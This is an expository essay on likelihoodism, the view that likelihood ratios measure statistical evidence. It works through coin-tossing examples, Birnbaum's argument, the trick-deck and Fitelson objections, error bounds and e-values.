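# Likelihoodism: can likelihoods alone guide belief and comparative confidence?

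## What does likelihoodism say about evidence?

Likelihoodism is a view about evidence in statistics and the philosophy of science. Likelihoodists hold that data favour one hypothesis over another when the data are more probable under the first than under the second, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly they do so. They offer this as an alternative to the two main schools of statistics. Frequentists judge a method by how often it would err over many repetitions. Bayesians assign probabilities to the hypotheses themselves and revise them as data come in.

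Likelihoodism is appealing partly because people who agree on very little else can agree on likelihoods. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, uses the example of the hypothesis that 25 per cent of philosophy undergraduates are introverts. Someone with no opinion on whether that is true can still see that, if it is, a philosophy undergraduate picked at random has a 0.25 probability of being an introvert. Most of the controversy is about what this agreement leaves out, since someone can know that the evidence favours a hypothesis without knowing whether to believe it.

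### Likelihood, prior and posterior

The basic quantity is P(E|H), how probable the evidence E would be if the hypothesis H were true. Statisticians call it the likelihood of H. The name often causes confusion because "likely" and "probable" mean the same thing in ordinary English, but the likelihood of H is not the probability of H. For example, a two-headed coin always lands heads, so if a coin is tossed once and lands heads, the hypothesis that it has two heads has a likelihood of 1, the highest possible. That one toss doesn't show that the coin has two heads.

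The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before someone takes the evidence into account, and the posterior, P(H|E), is its probability afterward. Some priors rest on frequencies, such as the share of a population that has a disease. Others express only one person's degree of belief, and likelihoodists want to keep these subjective priors out of science.

A hypothesis has a definite likelihood only if it fixes a probability for every possible outcome. Statisticians call such a hypothesis simple. James Hawthorne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, gives the example that a coin's chance of landing heads is precisely 0.65. "Either 0.65 or 0.75" and "greater than 0.65" are composite, because each is true if any one of a set of simple hypotheses is true. The most awkward composite hypothesis is the catch-all,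 which holds that none of the stated hypotheses is true.

### Seven heads in ten tosses

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets seven heads. Hypothesis A is that the coin has a 0.7 chance of heads on every toss, and hypothesis B is that it is fair. Seven heads can fall among ten tosses in 120 different orders, so the two likelihoods are:

P(7 heads | A) = 120 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3³ ≈ 0.267

P(7 heads | B) = 120 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.117

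Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.28 in favour of A. The 120 cancels, so recording the exact order of heads and tails gives the same ratio as recording only the totals. Each head multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each tail multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so seven heads and three tails give about 2.28.

Other biases give other likelihoods for the same seven heads:

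| Chance of heads | Likelihood | Ratio to the fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.215 | 1.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.267 | 2.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.201 | 1.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.057 | 0.49 |

No likelihood here is large, since even the best-fitting coin, with a 0.7 chance of heads, would produce exactly seven heads only about a quarter of the time. Likelihoodists look only at the ratios of likelihoods, so this does not matter to them. Hawthorne illustrates the point with two experiments. If the outcome of the first is 1,000 times more probable than the outcome of the second on each of two hypotheses, the two outcomes are equally strong evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

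Likelihoods also differ from probabilities in how they add. The likelihoods of the five simple hypotheses 0.6, 0.65, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8 total about 1.19, whereas the probabilities of rival hypotheses cannot total more than 1. This is why composite hypotheses cause difficulty. Suppose a composite hypothesis says that the coin's chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.9. Its likelihood is a weighted average of 0.215 and 0.057. With equal weights it is 0.136, which is higher than the fair coin's 0.117. With a quarter of the weight on 0.6 and three quarters on 0.9, it is 0.097, which is lower. The tosses don't determine these weights. Choosing them amounts to choosing a prior over the two values, which likelihoodists decline to do.

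R. A. Fisher, the statistician who gave likelihood its technical sense, compared "the likelihood of A or B" to "the income of Peter or Paul", because neither can be stated until we know which one is meant. Barnard (1972) quotes this remark in *The Logic of Statistical Inference*, a review of a book by the philosopher Ian Hacking, and adds a reason why hypotheses differ from outcomes in this respect. An experimenter can combine several outcomes into a single outcome by changing the apparatus, for instance by hiding the individual tosses and showing only the total score on a counter. There is no general way to combine several hypotheses into a simple hypothesis, though it can be done in special cases.

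### The law of likelihood

Likelihoodists build their account on a principle that Hacking named the law of likelihood. In its weak form, evidence E supports hypothesis A over hypothesis B exactly when P(E|A) is greater than P(E|B). The strong form adds that the likelihood ratio P(E|A)/P(E|B) measures how strongly E supports A over B. Under the weak form, the coin data support a 0.7 chance over fairness, and the strong form sets the degree of that support at 2.28.

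Richard Royall, an American biostatistician, proposed benchmarks for the strength of evidence, which *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (2009) repeats. A likelihood ratio above 8 is "fairly strong" evidence, and 32 is the benchmark for "strong". When a two-headed coin is compared with a fair one, each head doubles the ratio, so three heads in a row give a ratio of 8 and five give 32. The ratio of 2.28 from our seven heads in ten is well below both benchmarks. If 70 per cent of tosses continued to land heads, the ratio would be about 12 after thirty tosses and about 61 after fifty.

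Cut-offs such as 8 are conventions. Nothing in the mathematics changes at 8, and writers use the labels differently. Tokhadze treats 8 as the start of "strong" evidence, but calls the cut-off arbitrary and warns that what counts as strong depends on the hypotheses and evidence in question. The strong form of the law makes a more ambitious claim, that a ratio of 8 means the same strength of evidence in genetics as in coin tossing, and critics of the law have attacked that claim.

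Bayesians don't need to defend the law of likelihood separately, because it follows from Bayes' theorem, as the next few lines show. Likelihoodists can't derive it this way because they refuse to assume that hypotheses have probabilities. Hawthorne explains that they must therefore state the law as an axiom and restrict it to hypotheses with well-defined likelihoods.

### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

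Bayes' theorem gives the posterior of each hypothesis as its likelihood times its prior, divided by the probability of the evidence:

P(A|E) = P(E|A) × P(A) / P(E)  and  P(B|E) = P(E|B) × P(B) / P(E)

Divide the first equation by the second, and P(E) cancels:

posterior ratio of A to B = likelihood ratio × prior ratio

This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The posterior ratio is P(A|E)/P(B|E), and the prior ratio is P(A)/P(B). The formula separates what the data contribute to the comparison from how probable the hypotheses were beforehand. People who accept the same likelihoods multiply their prior ratios by the same factor, even if those prior ratios differ.

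*The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism* (Titelbaum 2022) describes two investigators, Fiona and Grace, who draw balls from an urn that holds ten, some black and some white. At first, Fiona expects mostly white balls and Grace mostly black. They draw four times, putting the ball back each time, and see two of each colour. This result is 2.44 times as probable if the urn holds five black balls as it is if the urn holds eight, so both women multiply their odds for five over eight by 2.44. They still disagree afterwards, though less than before.

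### The same tosses in other hands

A frequentist who wants to know whether the coin is fair asks how surprising the result would be if it were. Evans (2024), in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence*, describes the underlying idea as a thought experiment in which we imagine the data as one member of a long sequence of basically identical situations and ask how well a method would do across the sequence. The usual tool is the p-value, the probability, if the hypothesis under test is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses with probability 176/1,024, or about 0.17. This is far above the customary cut-off of 0.05, so the frequentist does not reject fairness. Likelihoodists are also reluctant to put probabilities on hypotheses and work only with the probabilities of outcomes, but they reject the p-value. One complaint is that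 it considers only one hypothesis, and data that are improbable on that hypothesis may be even more improbable on its rival. Tokhadze gives the example of two people who share a gene variant that one person in 10,000 carries. The probability of this is only 0.00005 if they are siblings, but it is 0.00000001 if they are unrelated, so the ratio is 5,000 in favour of siblings.

The other complaint is that the p-value depends on results that never happened. The 0.17 includes the probabilities of eight, nine and ten heads, though the coin came up heads only seven times. So the p-value can change with the experimenter's plans. Suppose the experimenter had planned to toss until the third tail, which came on the tenth toss. There are still seven heads and three tails, but different results now count as "at least as extreme", and the p-value for the fair coin drops to 46/512, about 0.09. The likelihoods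 change too, since only 36 orders end on the third tail, but they change in the same proportion for every possible bias, so the ratio stays at 2.28. Likelihoodists therefore hold that the two experiments gave the same evidence. This is an instance of the likelihood principle, under which outcomes are equivalent as evidence if their likelihoods are proportional across all the hypotheses. The principle follows from the strong form of the law. Frequentists reject the principle because they care how often a method goes wrong, and that depends on the stopping rule.

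A Bayesian multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio of 2.28. If the coin came from a bag in which half the coins are fair and half have a 0.7 chance of heads, the probability that this one is biased rises from 0.5 to about 0.69. If only one coin in a hundred is biased, it rises from 0.01 to about 0.022. Likelihoodists agree that the data enter only through the likelihoods, and most of them accept the priors in this example because they are facts about what is in the bag. They object to priors that have no such empirical basis. Titelbaum calls this worry the Problem of the Priors, but notes that a prior without an empirical basis need not be a whim, since it can reflect a considered trade-off between, say, a theory's simplicity and its strength. Likelihoodists reply that scientists may weigh such things differently, and that a published result should not depend on whose weighing went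 into it. Hawthorne reports that, on this view, journals should print the likelihoods and let readers work out posteriors if they want them.

### Support for, and support over

Bayesians usually define "support" differently as well. On their standard definition, E supports H when it raises H's probability, that is, when P(H|E) is greater than P(H). This definition involves only one hypothesis, but under the law of likelihood, evidence can only support H over another hypothesis.

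The tosses show how the two notions differ. Suppose the coin's chance of heads must be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. On the Bayesian definition, whether seven heads in ten support the hypothesis that the coin is fair depends on the priors. For someone who begins with equal priors, the probability of fairness falls from 0.33 to about 0.27, so the data do not support it. For someone who begins with a probability of 0.7 on the 0.9 coin, 0.2 on the fair one and 0.1 on the 0.7 coin, it rises from 0.20 to about 0.26, so the data do support it. Both can still agree that the data support the 0.7 coin over the fair one by a factor of 2.28, and the fair one over the 0.9 coin by a factor of about 2.04.

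A likelihoodist will say that the agreement is worth having and that the original question was incomplete. But people do ask whether the evidence supports a theory, without naming a rival, and the likelihoodist cannot answer them.

### Where the view came from

The idea of comparing hypotheses by the probability they give to the data goes back to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777, according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015). Hacking (1972), in a review titled *Likelihood*, retells Bernoulli's example. Either a master archer or a novice has been shooting at a target, and the arrows cluster round the bull. If the novice shot them, something very improbable happened, so we favour the master, even though we don't know how the two decided who would shoot. Leonhard Euler replied at once that this advice was metaphysics, not mathematics.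 Hacking agrees, and adds that frequentists and Bayesians have made metaphysical choices too.

Edwards (1997), in *What Did Fisher Mean by “Inverse Probability” in 1912–1922?*, records that Fisher defined "likelihood" in 1921, partly to clear up his own earlier use of "inverse probability". Fisher made maximum likelihood, the method of choosing the value that gives the data the highest probability, a standard tool of estimation. He wavered all his life on whether likelihood alone could measure evidence.

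In 1949 the British statistician George Barnard set out a theory in which the plausibility of hypotheses mirrors the plausibility of outcomes. In this theory, the plausibility of a hypothesis is its likelihood multiplied by a factor that depends only on the hypothesis. Barnard later interpreted this factor as something like a "prior likelihood" or "acceptability". He thought he needed it because a weird mathematical function may fit the data better than a straight line and still be less reasonable.

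The American statistician Allan Birnbaum gave the view its most famous argument in a 1962 paper, whose history Giere (1977) recounts in *Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence*. Birnbaum started from two ideas that many frequentists already accepted. The sufficiency principle holds that a summary that keeps all the relevant information, such as the number of heads without their order, is as good as the full data. The conditionality principle holds that when chance, such as a coin toss, selects which of two experiments to run, the experiment not run has no bearing on what the other one's result means. Birnbaum argued that these principles together entail the likelihood principle. The Bayesian L. J. Savage called the paper "a landmark in statistics" and hoped Birnbaum would become a Bayesian.

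Birnbaum moved away from the likelihood principle. By 1964 he had come to think that any good account of evidence must make strongly misleading evidence improbable, and that this requirement conflicts with the principle except when only two simple hypotheses are compared. When Edwards praised likelihood in *Nature*, Birnbaum wrote to the journal that he was not now among its "modern exponents", and he crossed out "now" on the copies of the letter he circulated himself.

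Hacking's *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965) introduced the law of likelihood by name, as a conjecture to be tested by its consequences, according to the book's chapter summaries. As Barnard reports it, Hacking's version was broader than the one in use today because it also covered predictions, so that given a known chance, the more probable outcome is the better supported. Hacking was cautious about belief from the start, writing that it "need not be reasonable positively to believe the best supported hypothesis". By 1972 he described himself as "pretty dubious" about the whole approach and named Barnard as the only person who had pressed it consistently.

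That comment came in his review of *Likelihood* (1972), by the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, the first scientist to write a systematic book defending the view. Edwards measured support by the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that support from independent pieces of data can be added. The ten tosses give A about 0.82 units of support over B, and another ten with the same result would raise this to 1.65. Edwards told anyone who asked what such numbers mean that they would learn by using them, as travellers learn what 30 degrees Celsius feels like. As for priors, he said that he had no degrees of belief in the genetic hypotheses he worked on, and that nobody was forcing him to bet on them.

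Royall's *Statistical Evidence* (1997) turned this into a programme for working statisticians, meant to avoid both "the illogic of the frequentists and the subjectivity of the Bayesians". Royall distinguished what the evidence supports from what to believe and what to do, and claimed only that likelihoods settle the first. The philosopher Elliott Sober narrowed the claim further in *Evidence and Evolution* (2008). According to Pfeifer's review of the book, Sober holds that one should be a Bayesian where priors have an objective basis and a hypothesis and its negation both have objective likelihoods. Otherwise, as with most general scientific theories, one should fall back on comparing likelihoods. For composite hypotheses, one should instead estimate how well a model will predict new data.

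## Do likelihoods alone measure evidence correctly?

Royall set aside questions of belief and action and claimed only that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly data support one hypothesis over another. That claim could be false even if nobody used the ratio to decide what to believe. Critics say the ratio mismeasures the strength of evidence and sometimes favors one hypothesis when the data support the other.

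### The case for the ratio

The best-known argument for measuring evidence by likelihoods alone is about objectivity. Suppose that two astronomers disagreed about Einstein's general theory of relativity before the eclipse of 1919, one thinking it probable and the other absurd. On Einstein's theory, starlight passing the edge of the sun bends by about 1.75 seconds of arc, and a Newtonian calculation gives half that. If the two astronomers agree on how accurate the photographs were, they will get the same ratio between the probabilities of the measured positions on the two theories. According to *QUOL*, a paper on a qualitative version of likelihoodism, Sober counts this measurement and Darwin's case for common ancestry as applications of the law of likelihood.

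Neither astronomer could have worked out a likelihood for the catch-all hypothesis that general relativity is false because, as Titelbaum points out, it isn't clear what its negation implies about any experiment. A Bayesian needs some value for that likelihood to calculate a posterior for Einstein's theory, but a likelihoodist can compare Einstein's theory with Newton's without one.

*QUOL* notes that scientists sometimes disagree about likelihoods, and that they do share some priors, because those priors encode historical data. Likelihoods also depend on a statistical model, so astronomers who model the errors in the photographs differently will get different likelihood ratios. Likelihoods are therefore more public than priors only by degree, though the contrast is sharp when the hypotheses themselves specify the probabilities of the data, as they do for coins and genes.

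Bayesians also use the likelihood ratio, because the data multiply everyone's odds by it. In Titelbaum's example, a positive medical test multiplies the odds of disease by 9. Someone who starts at even odds becomes 90 per cent confident that the patient is ill, while someone who starts at one in 1,000 ends below 1 per cent, though both agree on how strongly the result supports disease. Royall, whom Mayo (2014) quotes in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, says that it would be "simply and unequivocally wrong" to read a positive result as evidence against the disease, however rare the disease is.

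The likelihood ratio also handles evidence that is improbable on every hypothesis. Two siblings will seldom both carry the rare gene variant from the previous section, but two unrelated people will do so far less often, so by the ratio a shared variant is strong evidence that two people are siblings. If we instead counted data against every hypothesis that made them improbable, the shared variant would count against their being siblings.

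A p-value depends partly on results that could have occurred but didn't. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) retells a story about this by the statistician John Pratt. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes, and a statistician calculates a p-value from the readings. The statistician then notices that the voltmeter only reads up to 10. No reading reached 10, but the limit changes which readings were possible, so the p-value has to be recalculated. The engineer says she would have used a second meter with a higher range if any reading had reached 10, and the statistician is satisfied. The next day the engineer discovers that the second meter was broken, and the statistician asks for a new analysis. She is astounded, because she learned exactly what she would have learned if the second meter had worked. The likelihoods of the actual readings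 are the same throughout.

In another example from Chugg and colleagues, a trial of 50 patients yields a p-value of 0.1, which is promising but not conclusive, so the researchers' boss pays for 30 more patients. Standard ways of combining p-values fail here because they assume that the researchers would have gathered the second batch whatever the first had shown. The likelihood ratios from the two batches can still be multiplied, no matter who decided to continue or why.

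In *Contrastive Confirmation*, Chandler (2013) compared four probabilistic accounts of what it means for evidence to support one hypothesis rather than another, and preferred the law of likelihood to the other three.

### Birnbaum's argument

Birnbaum's 1962 argument, aimed at frequentists, derives the likelihood principle from the sufficiency and conditionality principles without using priors. The two coin experiments of the previous section illustrate the derivation. The first plan was to toss ten times, and the second was to toss until the third tail. If p is the coin's chance of heads, seven heads and three tails give a likelihood of 120 × p⁷(1 − p)³ under the first plan and 36 × p⁷(1 − p)³ under the second.

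Imagine a larger experiment in which someone first flips a separate, fair coin to decide which plan to follow. Two of its possible outcomes are "first plan, seven heads and three tails" and "second plan, seven heads and three tails". Their probabilities are half the figures above, 60 × p⁷(1 − p)³ and 18 × p⁷(1 − p)³. Suppose we hear that one of these two outcomes occurred, but not which. The probability that it was the first is 60/78, about 0.77, whatever p is. We would therefore learn nothing about p from finding out which it was, so by the sufficiency principle the two outcomes are equally good evidence about p.

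The conditionality principle completes the argument. Once the fair coin has selected a plan, the result means what it would have meant if nobody had considered the other plan. So a result of seven heads and three tails is the same evidence under either plan. The argument uses the numbers 120 and 36 only as constant factors, so it covers any two outcomes whose likelihoods are proportional, which is the likelihood principle.

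Statisticians still dispute the proof of the likelihood principle. Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, notes that Mayo published a disproof and that the philosopher Greg Gandenberger answered with a different proof. Bayesians don't need either proof. Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, points out that if two data sets have proportional likelihoods, the constant of proportionality appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels, so the posteriors are the same.

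Even if Birnbaum's proof is sound, it establishes less than likelihoodists want. Steel separates two claims that go by the same name. The first, which Birnbaum's proof addresses, concerns two bodies of data and a single set of hypotheses. The second concerns a single body of data and two hypotheses, and holds that if the data are equally probable on both hypotheses, they support both equally. Steel finds no compelling Bayesian argument for or against the second claim. Birnbaum's theorem implies that the two coin experiments provide equivalent evidence, but it doesn't establish how strongly either supports a 0.7 chance of heads over a fair coin, or that a ratio is the right measure of that support. For those further conclusions, likelihoodists have to rely on how the law performs in particular cases.

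### The trick deck

Royall himself described a case that is awkward for likelihoodism. Someone shuffles a deck of cards and turns over the top one, which is the ace of diamonds. This result was certain if the deck consists of 52 aces of diamonds, and had a probability of 1/52 if the deck is normal. The likelihood ratio is therefore 52 in favour of the trick deck, well above Royall's benchmark of 32 for strong evidence. Any other card would have favoured a deck of 52 copies of that card just as strongly, so a card drawn from a normal deck always provides strong evidence for some trick deck over a normal one.

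Royall accepts this, and thinks people who find it absurd are confusing evidence with belief. If you thought the odds were a million to one against a deck of 52 aces of diamonds, drawing an ace of diamonds brings them down to about 19,000 to one against. You are right to still believe that the deck is normal, even though the card was strong evidence for the trick deck.

This reply is better than it looks, because two hypotheses are easy to confuse. The card supports "52 aces of diamonds" over "normal", but it needn't support "some trick deck" over "normal". If the 52 possible trick decks are equally probable, the chance that a trick deck shows the ace of diamonds is 1/52, the same as for a normal deck, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The card multiplies the odds on one trick deck against a normal deck by 52 and rules out the other 51 trick decks.

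A likelihoodist isn't entitled to assume that the 52 trick decks are equally probable. Lew gets the same result without that assumption, using urns. One urn holds 10,000 balls of a single colour, but we don't know which colour. The other holds 100 balls of that colour and 9,900 balls of 200 other colours. We can't tell which urn we have from one ball, since it has to be some colour. Lew's likelihoods agree with this if we count the colours drawn and ignore which they are. One ball shows one colour from either urn, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If a second ball matches the first, the ratio is at least 100 in favour of the single-colour urn. If it doesn't match, that urn is ruled out.

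Mayo, a philosopher who defends a frequentist account of evidence, thinks that Royall's appeal to prior belief misses the problem. Suppose a drug trial finds no overall benefit, and the researchers search through subgroups until they find one that seems to have benefited. The hypothesis that the drug helps this subgroup may be plausible, and its prior and likelihood are the same whether the researchers named the subgroup before or after the trial. Mayo says that the evidence is nonetheless much worse if they found the subgroup by searching, as when a marksman fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

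If the likelihood ratio doesn't distinguish a hypothesis found by hunting through the data from one that was tested, investigators have to do so through their own priors. Mayo also objects to this, because investigators are the people most likely to favour their pet theories. She recalls raising the objection with Royall over lunch in about 1998, and says he answered that he was doing statistics and didn't know about these philosophical issues.

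Barnard had already pointed out that the problem arises for any data, because there is always a rival hypothesis "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives any particular sequence of ten tosses a probability of 1/1,024, while the hypothesis that the coin was bound to produce the observed sequence gives that sequence a probability of 1.

Lew replies that the law of likelihood doesn't cover this comparison. Statisticians define likelihoods only up to an arbitrary constant, and the constant cancels only when both likelihoods come from the same statistical model. The usual model of coin-tossing has one unknown chance of heads that stays the same from toss to toss. Barnard's hypothesis needs a separate chance for each toss, so it belongs to a different model. Edwards wrote the same restriction into his statement of the principle, which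 begins "Within the framework of a statistical model".

When Lew made this point in the discussion beneath Mayo's essay, someone asked what stops us from expanding the model to include both hypotheses. Lew answered that the expanded model might not give fully defined probabilities. But it often will. A model containing the normal deck and the 52 trick decks assigns a definite probability to every card, and one containing the fair coin and the 1,024 predetermined sequences assigns a definite probability to every sequence of tosses. In the 2015 paper, Lew says that the analyst's choice of model is arbitrary, that no sensible analyst would include such a hypothesis, and that weighing the two parts of a combined model would require prior probabilities. That amounts to Royall's reply again. The one-model rule excludes Barnard's hypothesis only if the analyst has already decided that it isn't worth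 considering.

### How often can the ratio mislead?

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, two founders of frequentist testing, argued in 1930 that we can't call a likelihood ratio large until we know how often ratios of that size occur when the hypothesis under test is true. Mayo's *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) takes up their argument. How often such ratios occur has a simple answer if the rival hypothesis is chosen in advance.

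Let B be true, and let A be a rival that someone named before seeing the data. Collect all the outcomes that would give a ratio of at least k in favour of A. For each of them P(x|A) is at least k times P(x|B), which means that P(x|B) is at most P(x|A)/k. Now add up over all these outcomes. Their total probability on B is at most 1/k times their total probability on A. The total on A can't exceed 1, so:

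P(ratio in favour of A reaches k, if B is true) ≤ 1/k

Strong misleading evidence is therefore rare. A fair coin has at most a 1 in 8 chance of producing a likelihood ratio of at least 8 in favor of a given bias, and the chance is often much lower. In ten tosses, for example, a ratio of at least 8 favoring a 0.7 chance of heads over a fair coin requires nine or ten heads, which a fair coin produces with probability 11/1,024, or about 0.01.

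Chugg and colleagues derive the same bound from the ratio's expected value. If B is true, that value is the sum of P(x|B) × P(x|A)/P(x|B) over all outcomes. The P(x|B) terms cancel, leaving the sum of P(x|A), which is 1. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative and averages 1 reaches k at most 1/k of the time. Ville's inequality, a stronger version, covers experiments that go on indefinitely. Someone who keeps tossing a fair coin in the hope of reaching a ratio of 8 in favor of a 0.7 chance of heads has at most a one in eight chance of ever succeeding.

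The deck example shows why the rival has to be named in advance. If you name the deck of 52 aces of diamonds before the draw, a normal deck will produce a ratio of 52 in its favor only when the ace of diamonds comes up. This has probability 1/52, which equals the bound. If you wait to see the card and then name the matching trick deck, the ratio is always 52, so its average is 52 instead of 1, and the probability of strong misleading evidence is 1.

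Birnbaum published a similar example in 1969, which helps explain why he gave up the likelihood principle. An instrument gives one whole-number reading of an unknown quantity. Either it makes no errors, or its readings can be wrong by up to 99 in either direction, in which case no reading has a probability above 0.01. Suppose it reads 17. The hypothesis "no errors, and the quantity is 17" gives this reading a probability of 1, so its likelihood is at least 100 times that of any hypothesis on which the instrument is unreliable. Even if the instrument is unreliable, any reading it gives will favor some no-error hypothesis this strongly. Hacking called a closely related result "monstrous".

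Lew treats the instrument like the urns, and says that to learn about the instrument and not the quantity, we should count the different readings it has given. One reading is neutral between the two hypotheses. Two identical readings favour the error-free instrument by 150 to 1, and two different readings prove that the instrument makes errors. Lew adds that the trouble arises only when there are more unknowns than data. This explains the example well, but the law of likelihood does not include a rule to count readings. An analyst needs some further principle to choose which likelihoods to compare.

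In Mayo's favourite example, which involves plenty of data, a researcher takes normally distributed measurements of a quantity whose true value is zero. The researcher keeps going until the p-value for zero falls below 0.05, which eventually happens. At that point the best-fitting value has a likelihood about 6.8 times that of zero, and the researcher can make this ratio as high as they like by continuing long enough. Ville's inequality doesn't limit the chance of this, because the best-fitting value changes with the data.

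A hypothesis formed after the data can still count. Suppose you learn, after turning over the ace, that the shop sells only normal decks and decks of 52 aces of diamonds. You thought of the trick deck after the draw, but 52 now seems the right figure. Mayo agrees that not every hypothesis fitted to the data is a problem. Whether it is a problem depends on how many other rivals were available. If there are m rivals, all listed in advance, the probability that at least one of them reaches a ratio of k is at most m/k. With 52 trick decks and a ratio of 52, that bound is 1, so it gives no protection.

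The likelihood ratio does not depend on m, the number of rivals. Frequentists account for m in the error rate, and Bayesians do so by spreading their prior over the m rivals, but pure likelihoodists have no way to account for it. They can use the 1/k bound when planning an experiment, to check that it will seldom mislead. But once they have seen the card, under the likelihood principle they cannot treat a ratio of 52 for a rival named in advance as better evidence than one for a rival picked out of 52 afterwards.

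### E-values

Chugg and colleagues propose a measure, the e-value, that keeps the 1/k bound without requiring two simple hypotheses. An e-value is any quantity calculated from the data that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. If the hypothesis is composite, this must hold whichever of its members is true. The same proof from averages then shows that a true hypothesis produces an e-value of k or more with probability at most 1/k.

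An e-value is like the payout of a bet against a hypothesis. A statistician pays a dollar for a ticket whose payout depends on the data and which gives no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. If the ticket pays 50 dollars, either the hypothesis is false or something improbable has happened. When someone tests one simple hypothesis against another, the likelihood ratio is such a payout, and it is the one that makes money grow fastest in the long run if the rival hypothesis is true.

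The gain is clearest with composite hypotheses. For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten, the likelihoods of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 as the chance of heads are 0.117, 0.215 and 0.267. To test the hypothesis that the chance is either 0.5 or 0.6 against the rival of 0.7, we divide the rival's likelihood by the larger of the other two, which gives 0.267/0.215, or about 1.24. This is an e-value because it is never larger than the likelihood ratio against whichever of the two values is true. Calculating it requires no weights for 0.5 and 0.6, which likelihoodists would have had to get from a prior.

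E-values can also measure evidence against a hypothesis when no one has a serious rival to propose, which Royall held was impossible. Chugg and colleagues cite work by Ryabko and Monarev, who ran the output of standard random number generators through compression programs such as zip. If the bits are truly random, the probability of saving ten or more is at most 1/1,024. The number of bits saved is the base-2 logarithm of an e-value, so significant compression is strong evidence that the bits aren't random, though it would be odd to call it evidence for some hypothesis that zip represents.

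The paper collects 21 criteria that likelihoodists, Bayesians, frequentists and others have wanted a measure of evidence to meet, and evaluates the main candidates against them. Some of the results are below. A maximised ratio uses the best-fitting member of each composite hypothesis, while a Bayes factor averages the likelihoods of the members, weighted by priors, which are subjective here.

| Criterion | p-value | Ratio of two simple hypotheses | Maximised ratio | Bayes factor | All e-values |
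|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every analyst the same answer | partly | yes | yes | no | partly |
| Same value means same strength at any sample size | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Works for one hypothesis with no rival | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Handles composite hypotheses | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bounds long-run error | yes | yes | partly | no | yes |
| Obeys the strict likelihood principle | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
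| Allows stopping at any time | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The likelihood ratio of two simple hypotheses meets 16 of the 21 criteria. It fails four because it can only compare two simple hypotheses, and the fifth because it can't combine studies when nobody knows how they depend on each other. Chugg and colleagues warn against treating the list as a scorecard, since the criteria don't carry equal weight and each tradition rejects some of them. Every e-value fully meets the same 12 criteria, and each of the others is met at least in part by some e-value. For example, the version designed for data that arrive one at a time allows stopping at any point.

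The main drawback of e-values is that one problem can have many of them, so analysts who bet differently may report different numbers from the same data. A low e-value also needn't favour the hypothesis under test, because a statistician who chooses a bet that always pays exactly one dollar will learn nothing whatever the data are. Likelihoodists wanted a measure fixed by the data and the hypotheses alone. E-values lack that property, but they provide error bounds and can handle composite hypotheses. Someone who cares about subgroups found by searching the data will probably think this a good trade, but it isn't a defence of the view that likelihoods alone are enough.

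### A spade and two black hypotheses

The objections so far concern the strength of evidence, but the philosopher Branden Fitelson has a case in which the law of likelihood seems to get its direction wrong. Someone draws a card at random from a normal deck and tells you only that it is a spade. If the card is the ace of spades, the probability that it is a spade is 1. If it is black, the probability is 0.5, because half of the black cards are spades. According to the law, the evidence therefore favors the ace of spades over a black card by a factor of 2. But every spade is black, so the evidence proves that the card is black and leaves only a 1 in 13 probability that it is the ace.

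Bayesians don't all react in the same way, because they measure support for a single hypothesis differently. Steel discusses three common measures. The first is the difference between the posterior and the prior. Learning that the card is a spade raises the probability of "black" by 0.5 and that of "ace of spades" by only about 0.06. The second is the likelihood ratio of a hypothesis to its negation, which is infinite for "black", because no red card is a spade, and 4.25 for "ace of spades". The third divides the posterior by the prior, which gives 2 for "black" and 4 for "ace of spades". Only the third measure always ranks hypotheses as the law of likelihood does.

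Likelihoodists usually reply that the law applies only to hypotheses that can't both be true. Skillful Reasoning's *Probabilistic Models of Evidence*, a teaching text, includes this condition in its statement of the law. The condition excludes Fitelson's case, because the ace of spades is a black card and so both hypotheses can be true. It also excludes every other case in which the law favours a hypothesis A over a hypothesis B that the evidence entails. If A rules out B, then A and the evidence can't both be true, so the likelihood of A is 0 and the law can't favour it over B.

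The proviso doesn't end the disagreement with Bayesians, though. The ace of spades and "a black card other than the ace of spades" can't both be true. Of the 25 other black cards, 12 are spades, so the second likelihood is 0.48 and the law favours the ace by about 2.08. The difference measure still favours the other black cards, because their probability rises by about 0.44 while that of the ace rises by 0.06. The likelihoodist has the stronger case here, at least for comparing the two, because the evidence moved the odds of the ace against the other black cards from 1:25 to 1:12. The difference measure measures how much each hypothesis gained on its own.

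The proviso is also a problem because people often want to compare hypotheses that overlap. A detective may ask whether the evidence points to Ann or to Bob, even though they could have committed the crime together. To use the law, the detective has to compare "Ann alone", "Bob alone" and "both". "Ann did it" is then a composite hypothesis that covers "Ann alone" and "both", and its likelihood depends on how probable it is that she had help.

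### Does a ratio mean the same thing everywhere?

Another reason Hacking gave up the view in 1972 was that he doubted equal likelihood ratios represent equal support in different problems. If they don't, the strong form of the law of likelihood is false.

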